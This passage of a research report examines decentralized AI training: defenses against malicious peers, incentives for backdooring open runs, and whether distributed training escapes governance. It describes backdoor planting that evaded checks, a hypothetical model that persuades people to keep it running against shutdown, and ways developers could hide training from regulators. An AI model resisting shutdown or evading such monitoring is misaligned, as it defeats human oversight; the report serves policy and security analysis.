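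CrowdGPT publishes a checksum for each file of starting parameters so that participants can confirm that nobody has altered their download. The checksum doesn't protect the model from participants who send back false updates. The project's description mentions no check on updates, so it is unknown how CrowdGPT handles false ones. Attackers also have little to gain from corrupting a model this small, which has no useful abilities yet.

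### The runs compared

The table lists the main runs by date. "Zero" means that a single attacker can control the result. Blanchard and colleagues proved that this is true of any plain or weighted average.

| Run | Who could join | Role open to strangers | Who checked the work | Attacker fraction tolerated | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (late 2024, 10B) | Approved suppliers | None | Nobody | Zero (proved) | Not reported |
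| Templar-1B (2025, 1.2B) | Anyone | Training the whole model | A validator | Unknown | Not reported |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025, 32B) | Anyone with suitable hardware | Generating rollouts | Prime Intellect's validators | Unknown | About 1% for workers, plus validation |
| Consilience (2025, 40B) | Approved providers | None | Witnesses, for delivery only | Unknown | Not reported |
| Covenant-72B (late 2025, 72B) | Anyone with about eight B200 GPUs | Training the whole model | The leading validator | Unknown | Validation not reported; 31% of updates unused for all reasons |
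| Pluralis-8B (mid-2026, 8.6B) | Applicants who met the requirements, about 60 at a time | Training the middle stages | A gatekeeper checked software; nobody checked values | Zero in averaging (proved) | Not reported |
| Teutonic-I (mid-2026, 8.6B) | Anyone | Submitting a complete model | A validator | Unknown for backdoors; no averaging to attack | Not reported; over 90% of duels changed nothing |
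| Orion-100B (2026, 100B) | Nobody outside Macrocosmos | None | No check described | Unknown | Renting every machine |
| CrowdGPT (December 2026, 0.66B) | Apparently anyone | Training the model | No check described | Unknown | Unknown |

No run in the table is known to tolerate any attackers. The figures above zero all come from controlled experiments, such as BTARD's test with 31 attackers among 64 peers. Operators have therefore decided how open to make their runs without knowing how many attackers those runs could tolerate.

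### Evidence that security limits participation

Two early pretraining runs, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, used whitelists, and Nous Research called its approved environment "trusted". When Prime Intellect later opened a role to strangers, it credited a new verification method. Macrocosmos then faced attackers during IOTA's failed launch, and its next large run admitted no outsiders.

The open runs also had central parties. Templar-1B and Covenant-72B relied on a validator, INTELLECT-2 on a trusted training cluster, and Pluralis-8B on a gatekeeper and Pluralis's own averaging machines. Avraham and colleagues give the Authorizer three goals: to protect against malicious participants, to confirm that each machine can do its job, and to keep the group at a size that trains well.

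Central parties do several jobs, so their presence is weak evidence that participation is restricted for security. Pluralis ran the averaging on its own machines for reliability. It admitted applicants gradually because each arrival forced the network to reorganize the directory machines use to find one another. Pluralis would have needed both precautions even if every applicant had been honest.

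### Evidence that other limits mattered more

Participation widened and admission rules loosened between 2024 and 2026. INTELLECT-1 had 30 approved suppliers, at least 70 identities contributed to Covenant-72B without approval, and 176 operators supplied machines to Pluralis-8B. These counts are not directly comparable, since they measure suppliers, identities and operators.

The remaining barriers were mostly practical. Cruz, whose company competes with Covenant AI, argues that Covenant AI's run was open in its protocol but not in practice, because almost nobody could afford eight B200s. Covenant AI also struggled to find enough peers, while Pluralis turned most applicants away because its run was full.

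Pluralis set its bandwidth requirement by experiment. Avraham and colleagues simulated 16 contributors and four Pluralis machines at different connection speeds and delays. At 200 megabits per second, fewer than 15% of averaging rounds were incomplete, and even the incomplete rounds exchanged nearly all the data. Slower connections failed more often. The team therefore required 200 megabits per second and a round-trip delay of at most 80 milliseconds. They report no comparable experiment on how many unknown contributors would be safe.

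The best evidence against the security explanation is that Pluralis Research opened its run without a defense against adversarial peers. Its *Overview* of Agora lists that protection as future work, "not yet implemented". The company expected adversarial peers to appear eventually, yet it admitted 208 clients, including many whose owners it could not identify. If security had been the deciding factor, Pluralis would have kept its middle stages closed as well.

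Two things weaken this case. Companies that promote open training have little reason to advertise a fear of attackers, so their published reasons may understate it. The number of participants is also a poor guide to how much they contributed, because a run can be open to many people while one company supplies most of the computing power. At one moment during the Pluralis-8B run, a Pluralis Research dashboard attributed 92% of the computing power to Pluralis and 8% to contributors, though contributors later supplied much more.

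### Whitelists are not yet consortia

Evidence of caution is not enough to show that security pushes runs toward vetted consortia. INTELLECT-1 came closest to being such a consortium, with established companies among its partners. But in both INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, a single company approved the suppliers, which is simpler than having a group of organizations govern a run together.

When operators moved away from open participation, they switched from shared computers to computers under one company's control rather than forming a consortium. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster, and Macrocosmos rented all the machines for Orion-100B. A company that can afford to rent avoids both hostile strangers and negotiations with partners. The companies' stated reasons for the switch were mainly speed, reliability and cost.

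In October 2026, the Decentralization Research Center published a map of alternatives to concentrated AI, based on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. The map shows alternatives almost everywhere except in chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training. This is consistent with the existence of smaller training consortia, but it doesn't suggest that alliances have become a common way to train frontier models.

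Organizations would also have reasons to form a consortium that are unrelated to attackers. Partners who know one another can agree on when their machines will be available, who may use the model and who pays for failures. A new consortium would be evidence that security keeps participation restricted only if its members said they had rejected open participation because of attacks.

A consortium would still face the Byzantine problem. If ten members combine their updates with a plain average, a hacker who breaks into one member's servers can control the result. A contract makes it easier to find out who was responsible and seek compensation, but the members would still need checks or robust aggregation to protect the model from the attack.

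### The case that trust problems are solvable

In December 2025, Epoch AI predicted that trust problems would not ultimately impede training at scale. It gave no argument about malicious peers, but there is a good one.

Operators can open the roles that are easy to check and keep the others for themselves, so they don't need a way to verify any work from anyone. In INTELLECT-2, workers in open roles did roughly four-fifths of the run's computing. Where checking is harder, operators can combine deposits, random audits and limits on the size of each update. Tools such as RepOps are also making it easier to reproduce training exactly on different hardware.

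If all of this fails, an operator can still admit only approved peers. Large amounts of computing power probably belong mostly to organizations that could identify themselves and sign a contract, so a run could lose its anonymous participants and keep most of its capacity. Epoch AI's view is therefore compatible with the claim that security favors consortia, since Epoch AI predicts how large runs can become, not who will be allowed to join them. Runs might grow large despite trust problems because operators stop admitting strangers.

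The argument is weaker as a prediction that large runs will stay open. To estimate how far decentralized training could grow, Epoch AI compares it with Bitcoin, whose network has about $30 billion of infrastructure. Bitcoin is good evidence that strangers will buy expensive hardware when a network pays them, but not that an open network can safely use that hardware for training. Anyone can check a Bitcoin miner's answer with a quick calculation, and no equally quick check exists for a pseudo-gradient.

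### The case that openness has survived for lack of attackers

The opposing view is that these runs survived because sabotage wasn't worth the effort. Covenant-72B performed like a model from 2023, and people who wanted an open model could download better ones for free. A backdoor is useless to an attacker if nobody deploys the model. On this view, the success of an open run is not evidence that its defenses work.

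There is some support for this, since cheating tends to occur where participants can earn money. IOTA was designed to pay participants, and it came under attack at launch. Covenant AI paid in tokens and had to look for peers that copied others' work. Pluralis-8B offered contributors a public ranking, and Avraham and colleagues report no attack on it. Three runs are too few to establish a pattern, and Pluralis had no check that would have revealed a subtle attack.

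Cruz writes that Bittensor's adversarial setting helped to harden IOTA. This is plausible for cheats who want payment without doing the work, because they try often and operators can learn from each attempt. It is less plausible for backdoors, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a successful backdoor gives the operator nothing to learn from. In *Ghost in the Cloud* (2026), a single hostile participant planted a trigger that worked 80% of the time, despite one check on the model's performance and another that searched for harmful answers.

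### How the incentive changes as models gain value

A simple model shows when a paid attack becomes worthwhile. Suppose that success is worth V to the attacker, the chance of success is p, and the attacker must supply a fraction δ of a run whose computing costs K. Leaving aside deposits and any rewards earned along the way, the attack pays on average when

pV > δK

Six of the 20 places in Covenant-72B would have cost an attacker about $650,000. With a 10% chance of success, a backdoor would have to be worth more than $6.5 million to justify the cost. It is hard to see who would have valued a hidden behavior in that model so highly. But $6.5 million would be a small sum for a backdoor in a model that wrote software for banks or ran inside a government's computers.

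A larger run raises both sides of the inequality, since a more capable model is usually worth more and takes more computing to train. Security gets worse if the value to an attacker grows faster than the training cost. It also gets worse if a backdoor needs a fixed number of harmful updates instead of a fixed share of the run, because the attacker's cost would stay roughly the same while the value of the attack grew. The experiments with 250 poisoned documents hint that this is the case.

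Some motives for disrupting a training run don't depend on the model's quality. A competitor might want a rival's run to fail. In a network with a traded token, someone could bet on the price falling and then disrupt training. The price of Bittensor's token dropped 15% in two hours when Covenant AI left, so bad news about a single project can move the price.

Operators of more valuable runs would also have more to spend on defense and could demand larger deposits, so the growing incentive to attack doesn't make closure inevitable. Because of that incentive, though, a lack of attacks on models of little value is a poor guide to what would happen with a valuable one.

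### Low overhead usually depends on a trusted party

An operator that says it can't afford protection may be talking about computing time or about the loss of openness. The two costs tend to trade off against each other:

| Protection | Added computing | Who must be honest | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | None | Every approved peer | Members whose computers are hacked or faulty |
| TOPLOC, as in INTELLECT-2 | About 1% for workers, plus validation | Validators and the training cluster | Covers rollouts only, and not all cheats |
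| SENTINEL | Inexpensive machines without GPUs | Verifiers, first and last stages, and a majority in every stage | Backdoors and subtle changes to gradients |
| BTARD | 6% to 13% for validation | Peers with somewhat more than half of the computing power | Untested on large models or with many local steps |
| Verde with RepOps | About 230% in one test | The referee and one provider per job | Poisoned data and harmful instructions |
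| Cryptographic proof of training | At least 10,000 times the original work | No provider | Impractical for large models |

Vetting adds no computation because it replaces checks with trust in every member. TOPLOC and SENTINEL add little computation, but somebody has to run the validators or verifiers honestly. Verde needs much less trust but more than triples the computation. BTARD looks like an exception to this tradeoff, with low overhead and no central server, but its evidence comes from small models.

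No method in the table combines low overhead, little trust and proven coverage of large-scale pretraining. The open runs dealt with this by trusting a central party. Contributors could join without approval but had to accept the operator's validator or gatekeeper, so access widened while control stayed with the operator.

Removing a central party can make checks harder to add. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* describes Pluralis-13B, a systems test from September 2026 in which workers passed activations directly to one another. In Pluralis-8B, all activations had gone through trainers that the company ran. The new arrangement depends less on Pluralis, but *SENTINEL*'s checks were supposed to run on those trainers. Workers would now have to run the checks themselves, or Pluralis would have to put trusted machines back into the path.

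### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would come from an operator removing a practical obstacle without changing security. Pluralis may soon provide it. It has suggested letting contributors run the first stage, which it had kept to itself mainly for reliability. *SENTINEL* assumes this stage is honest. If Pluralis opens it without a new defense, reliability was probably the main obstacle. If the stage stays closed after ordinary contributors can handle the work, security is the more likely reason.

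Macrocosmos's plan allows a similar test. Once IOTA runs well on mixed and interruptible hardware, the company will have dealt with two of the main practical problems with using other people's computers. If it still takes a long time to admit strangers, that would suggest that concern about attackers is the reason.

Bandwidth should also become a weaker reason to restrict participation in pipeline training as models grow. Avraham and colleagues calculate that doubling a model's width doubles the data passed between stages but quadruples the computation within each stage. A contributor with a GPU of the same speed therefore needs only half the bandwidth to keep up. If operators of much wider models still exclude home connections, they must have another reason, which might be memory, delay or trust.

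None of this would show whether an open run survived because of its defenses or because nobody attacked it. To find out, an operator could offer a large reward to anyone who plants a specified harmless behavior in the model without being caught, and let contestants join the run under the same rules as everyone else. The operator would know which behavior to look for, so it could measure successful attacks as well as failed ones. It should also publish how many updates it rejected for each reason. If skilled teams repeatedly failed to claim a reward comparable to what a real attacker might gain, the defenses would partly explain why the run survived. If a team succeeded with a few ordinary accounts, the run had probably been safe more because attackers weren't interested than because of its defenses.

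## Whether distributed training escapes governance

Laws that target very large training runs work only if governments can find those runs. Rahman points out that data centers big enough for the most advanced models can't be hidden, because satellites can detect the buildings and regulators can monitor the power they draw. Spreading training over many small sites could make both methods ineffective.

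Epoch AI warns that decentralized projects limit the size of model that regulators can effectively control if enforcement depends on training happening in big data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Mueller's more sweeping view that AI compute is "just distributed computing". On this view, governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best.

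These warnings cover two different situations. A permissionless run has to recruit strangers, so it can hardly be secret, but it is hard to find anyone with the power to stop it. A single developer that spreads its work across many small sites to hide it is easy to stop once discovered, but it may never be discovered.

### The no-off problem

Long worries about the first situation. A few people can cut the power to a data center, but a model running on a network of independent owners keeps working as long as enough machines to hold it stay online. To shut it down, all the participants would have to withdraw at about the same time and give up whatever the model was earning them, without anyone new taking their places. Long adds that a model capable of influencing people might persuade them to contribute more machines.

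If good verification also ruled out derailing the run with bad gradients, Long writes, physically disrupting communications "may be the only remaining option".

How far distributed training escapes governance depends on what each peer holds. Every peer in Covenant-72B had the whole model, so an order to stop training would have left at least a dozen complete copies in private hands. A pipeline, which splits the model into stages held by different peers, is easier to break because the model stops working if every copy of a single stage goes offline. Pluralis ran all the machines in the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B, so it could have ended that run alone.

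Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Kryś and colleagues are less worried about stray copies, because serving a model to many people still takes specialized hardware, which usually sits in big clusters that governments can find. So authorities might prevent mass use of a dangerous model but still fail to stop a small group that needs only one copy.

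No existing run has the full no-off problem, since each has relied on some central party. Long argues that future runs could be enormous, mainly by pointing to Bitcoin. The Bitcoin network drew an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, some 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100 GPUs that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw. But mining machines can't train models, and they cost far less per watt than AI chips. Epoch AI compares cost instead of power and finds that Bitcoin's $30 billion of equipment would pay for roughly one gigawatt-scale AI data center. By that measure, a network as successful as Bitcoin could match a leading company's data center but not greatly exceed it.

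### Compute totals and legal thresholds

At six FLOP per parameter per token, the total for Covenant-72B was

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The largest decentralized pretraining runs with known totals are far below both the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and California's threshold of 10²⁶:

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Below the EU threshold by a factor of | Below the California threshold by a factor of |
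|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 21 | 210 |
| Consilience, as tested | 2.9 × 10²³ | 34 | 340 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 170 | 1,700 |
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10²² | 320 | 3,200 |

None of these runs escaped a compute threshold, because none was large enough for one to apply.

A group could exceed the EU figure without pretraining a model. Meta published the parameters of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Volunteers could download the model and continue training it with reinforcement learning, as INTELLECT-2 did with a smaller model from Alibaba. Kryś and colleagues consider this later stage especially suited to slow connections. But most of the resulting model's ability would come from the company that released the original.

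### How long catching up would take

In December 2025, when Epoch AI put decentralized runs 1,000-fold behind the frontier, they had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four every year:

years to catch up = ln(1,000) / ln(20/5) ≈ 5.0

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, possibly because it used less rounded figures.

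On these assumptions, verification adds little delay. A network that checked every calculation by repeating it would need twice the computing power to train the same model, so the gap would be 2,000-fold. The gap shrinks by a factor of four each year, so it halves every six months, and catching up would take half a year longer. The 3.3-fold overhead of Verde with RepOps would add about ten months.

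Slower growth makes a much bigger difference:

| Yearly growth of decentralized runs | Yearly growth of frontier runs | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap | Added delay if checking doubles the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5-fold | 5 | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 10 | 1 year |
| 6-fold | 5-fold | 38 | 3.8 years |
| 5-fold | 5-fold | Never | Not applicable |

Security concerns could therefore slow distributed training more by limiting who can join than by adding computation. If operators are afraid to admit strangers, they lose some of the computing power they would need for future growth. A fall from 20-fold to 10-fold growth would delay catch-up by five years, ten times as long as doubling the required computation would.

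Early signs suggest that 20-fold annual growth may not last. Covenant-72B finished in about December 2025, so the trend implied a run of nearly 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026. Pluralis-8B, the largest decentralized pretraining run of 2026 with a known total, used about 1/300 of that. Teutonic's participants may have used more compute altogether, but their total is unknown, and one slow year isn't enough to show that the trend has ended.

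Finding enough computing power is the main obstacle. Epoch AI put the Covenant-72B network at about 1/300 of the speed of the largest data centers. Dividing the run's total compute by its duration gives an average of about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which would make the network nearly 5,000 times slower than those data centers.

Epoch AI uses earlier projects to estimate how large decentralized training could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A network sustaining that speed for 100 days could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to cross the EU threshold. Kryś and colleagues caution that such figures don't apply directly to training, which is a very different workload. Bitcoin's $30 billion would pay for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Given these two cases, Epoch AI thinks the current growth could continue for another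 three to six years, but it doubts that decentralized runs will reach the frontier this decade.

Larger networks also waste more compute. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one DiLoCo peer to eight was equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued to 10,000 peers, a run would need six times the compute that a data center would need for the same result, and catching up would take another 1.3 years.

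The frontier's growth rate is uncertain too. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold. Chips also deliver about 1.37 times as much computation per dollar each year, so Anthropic's budget would buy roughly 5.5 times as much compute annually, and OpenAI's 4.1 times. These rates are consistent with Epoch AI's fivefold estimate only if the companies keep spending the same share of their budgets on their largest training runs.

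### Frontier models that need less compute

New figures from Anthropic suggest that the gap may be smaller than 1,000-fold. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 210 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. At Epoch AI's growth rates, decentralized runs would close a gap of that size in slightly under four years.

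The disclosure prompted a debate on the forum LessWrong. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models used more.

A model's ability depends on algorithms as well as compute. Anthropic needed less compute because it had better algorithms, which it has not published in full. A network with 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods of Covenant-72B would probably produce a much weaker model than Anthropic's.

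If those algorithms spread, they could matter more than distributed training. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a run no larger than Covenant-72B could match a current 10²⁶ FLOP model in 1.3 to 4.9 years. Barnett therefore rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and advances in distributed training as only difficult to reverse.

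Better algorithms also weaken compute thresholds for models trained in ordinary data centers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a warning by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss some highly capable models. Anthropic supported that figure in SB 53 as a starting point but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish also wants rules to take account of what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Even the lower threshold is 21 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

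### Who would be legally responsible

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The provider is the person or organization that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. A peer that only supplies computing power probably doesn't qualify. Covenant AI and Pluralis, which each planned a run and put its name on the model, are much more likely to qualify.

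Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the provider of a model developed by a consortium is usually the coordinator, although it may be the consortium itself. Regulators would therefore have an obvious party to deal with in a vetted consortium, but might not in a network with no coordinator. The guidelines also don't treat a website as the provider merely because someone uploads a model to it.

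The provider's duties depend on how much compute was used to train the model. The guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a rough lower limit for a general-purpose model. Covenant-72B meets this threshold, but INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B do not. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks, report incidents and keep it secure. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach, which brings the same duties.

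The Act exempts some open-source models from part of this. The license must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the parameters must be public. The provider doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Pluralis's proposed unextractable models wouldn't qualify at any size, because their parameters would never be public.

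Teutonic's competition would be harder to classify. Each winner improves on the previous winner's model, and 203 models won in the first contest. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the change takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Many small improvements could add up to a very different model without any one participant passing that limit.

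California's law applies to whoever trained a model above its threshold or initiated the training, which would cover an operator that used other people's machines. Rahman notes that the law requires transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million. Its most demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a volunteer project could train a very large model and avoid them.

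### Where authorities could intervene in an open run

A government that wanted to stop a permissionless run wouldn't need to find every peer. The runs so far have depended on a small number of companies and individuals:

| Point of control | Example | What an order could do | How participants might respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Pluralis's Authorizer | Turn away machines or close the run | Start again without a gatekeeper |
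| Scoring | Covenant-72B's leading validator | Stop accepting updates | Follow a different validator |
| Storage | Cloudflare, for Covenant-72B | Block the files that peers exchange | Change hosts or send files directly |
| Payment | Bittensor's tokens | Cut off rewards | Adopt another token or work unpaid |
| Hardware | Companies that rent out GPUs | Identify customers and end their rentals | Use private machines or a foreign provider |

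After Covenant AI broke with Bittensor, others restarted the company's subnets. Cutting off payment may similarly drive away an operator without preventing someone else from continuing its work.

Hardware is probably the hardest of these to replace. Participants can copy code in minutes, but each Covenant-72B peer was expected to have eight B200s, which few people own privately. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. A permissionless run near the frontier would need many of these data centers, whose owners are identifiable and hold business licenses.

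However, identifying customers may not reveal what they are doing. In "compute structuring", a developer splits one training run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small job. The term comes from "structuring" cash, which means dividing a large sum into deposits too small for a bank to report. Kryś and colleagues think that data volumes and network addresses might expose such a run, but only if cloud companies share information. They wrote in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly.

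Operators need validators and gatekeepers partly because peers can't reliably check one another. A protocol that let peers do this would make permissionless training safer for participants, but would also leave governments with fewer people to send orders to.

### The US rule on remote access to chips

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 moves partway toward treating scattered computers as one. It concerns companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, intends the rule to stop these companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computers in other countries.

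As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, an exporter needs a license if it knows a data center will use its advanced chips to give these companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit equals about 760 H100s, which would take roughly a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of full speed.

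The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers" taken together. These are facilities connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit just by dividing 2,000 chips among ten connected buildings.

The rule wasn't written for volunteer training and fits it poorly. Covenant-72B had about 24 peers active at a time, which with eight B200s each would have totaled around 7 million units, below the limit. A home computer isn't a data center in the ordinary sense, and it is unclear whether independent owners who exchange updates every 20 minutes would count as "linked". The rule also depends on the location of the customer's headquarters, and a network without a company behind it may not have one. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the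 method of adding up sites to be major issues.

### One developer with many small sites

The strongest case that distributed training can escape governance involves a developer that owns every machine. With no strangers taking part, it doesn't need robust aggregation, deposits or random audits. It can use DiLoCo with a plain average and deal only with ordinary faults and break-ins. The same is largely true of a consortium whose members trust one another. Governments therefore can't rely on the unsolved problems of permissionless training for protection against these groups.

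Rahman modeled such a developer under strict conditions. Each site could have no more computing power than 16 H100s, the limit for unregistered clusters in a treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. The sites communicated over 100-megabit internet connections, and training could take up to about two years. Rahman then looked for the lowest hardware cost at each scale:

| Target (FLOP) | Number of sites | Hardware cost | Compute an efficient data center would need for an equally good model |
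|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (limit in the proposed treaty) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ (California threshold) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The target already accounts for work lost through infrequent communication, compression and differences between the sites' copies. With 34 sites, only 37% of the raw computation counts toward the target. The last column also accounts for limited memory. Each site can hold only a fairly small model, so the developer has to train that model on far more text than is efficient.

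A well-funded startup could therefore secretly exceed the EU threshold, but secretly exceeding California's would take billions of dollars and thousands of sites. The larger run would also be a poor investment, because its model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently with a fifth of the compute.

Rahman calculates that at today's rapid pace of progress, no training run should last longer than about four and a half months, because a developer that started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. He sets the limit at two years because the treaty would slow everyone's progress. To finish in six months instead, a developer would need at least four times as many sites.

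The estimates also go well beyond the available experiments. Rahman estimated the efficiency losses from models with up to 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. He considers the basic finding robust but sees substantial uncertainty in the figures above 10²⁶ FLOP. He also assumes the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text for the largest runs.

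### How governments could find hidden sites

Monitoring network traffic is probably not a productive way to find distributed training runs. Rahman finds that sites in a run above 10²⁵ FLOP could each use less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average US household's upload speed of 57. Encryption hides the content, and the developer could send data at irregular times or through other servers. INTELLECT-1's peers exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues note that a developer could delay exchanges further to disguise the pattern. Barnett is slightly more hopeful about help from internet providers but accepts that a skilled adversary might evade them.

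Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else:

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other private groups | Against governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
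| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration based on memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

He recommends the last four. A chip registry is especially useful against distributed training, which wastes computation and so requires more chips. Chips could prove their location by answering coded messages from nearby servers, since a signal can't travel faster than light. But the chips already in use lack this feature, and it can't be added to many of them.

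The memory rule would close a gap in existing proposals, which define a large cluster only by its speed. Fifty older A100 GPUs are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280, so a site with A100s can train a much larger model without registering. If sites with more than 1,280 gigabytes also had to register, Rahman estimates that the largest model an unregistered site could hold would fall from 240 billion to 91 billion parameters. A hidden run at 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50% more, which would not deter a determined developer. But the developer would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and every extra site makes discovery more likely.

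The people involved in a distributed training operation may be easier to detect than its machines, because someone has to buy, install and repair equipment at every site, and any of those workers could report the operation. Rahman suggests copying a US financial regulator's program that pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. Large hardware purchases also leave financial records. Inspectors who find one site may find evidence of the rest, but they would need to visit several at once, because newer methods let training continue after some sites are lost.

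All this is easier against a private company than against a government, which can keep its purchases secret and punish informants. Barnett adds that countries may refuse to let rivals inspect military data centers even if they have nothing to hide.

A secret consortium would be more vulnerable than a single owner. Its members couldn't take one another to court over an illegal project, and each additional organization would bring more people who might talk. An informant inside one member organization could also sabotage the model with harmful updates. A consortium that operates openly makes governance easier, because its members are known and the EU's rules usually make its coordinator responsible for the model.
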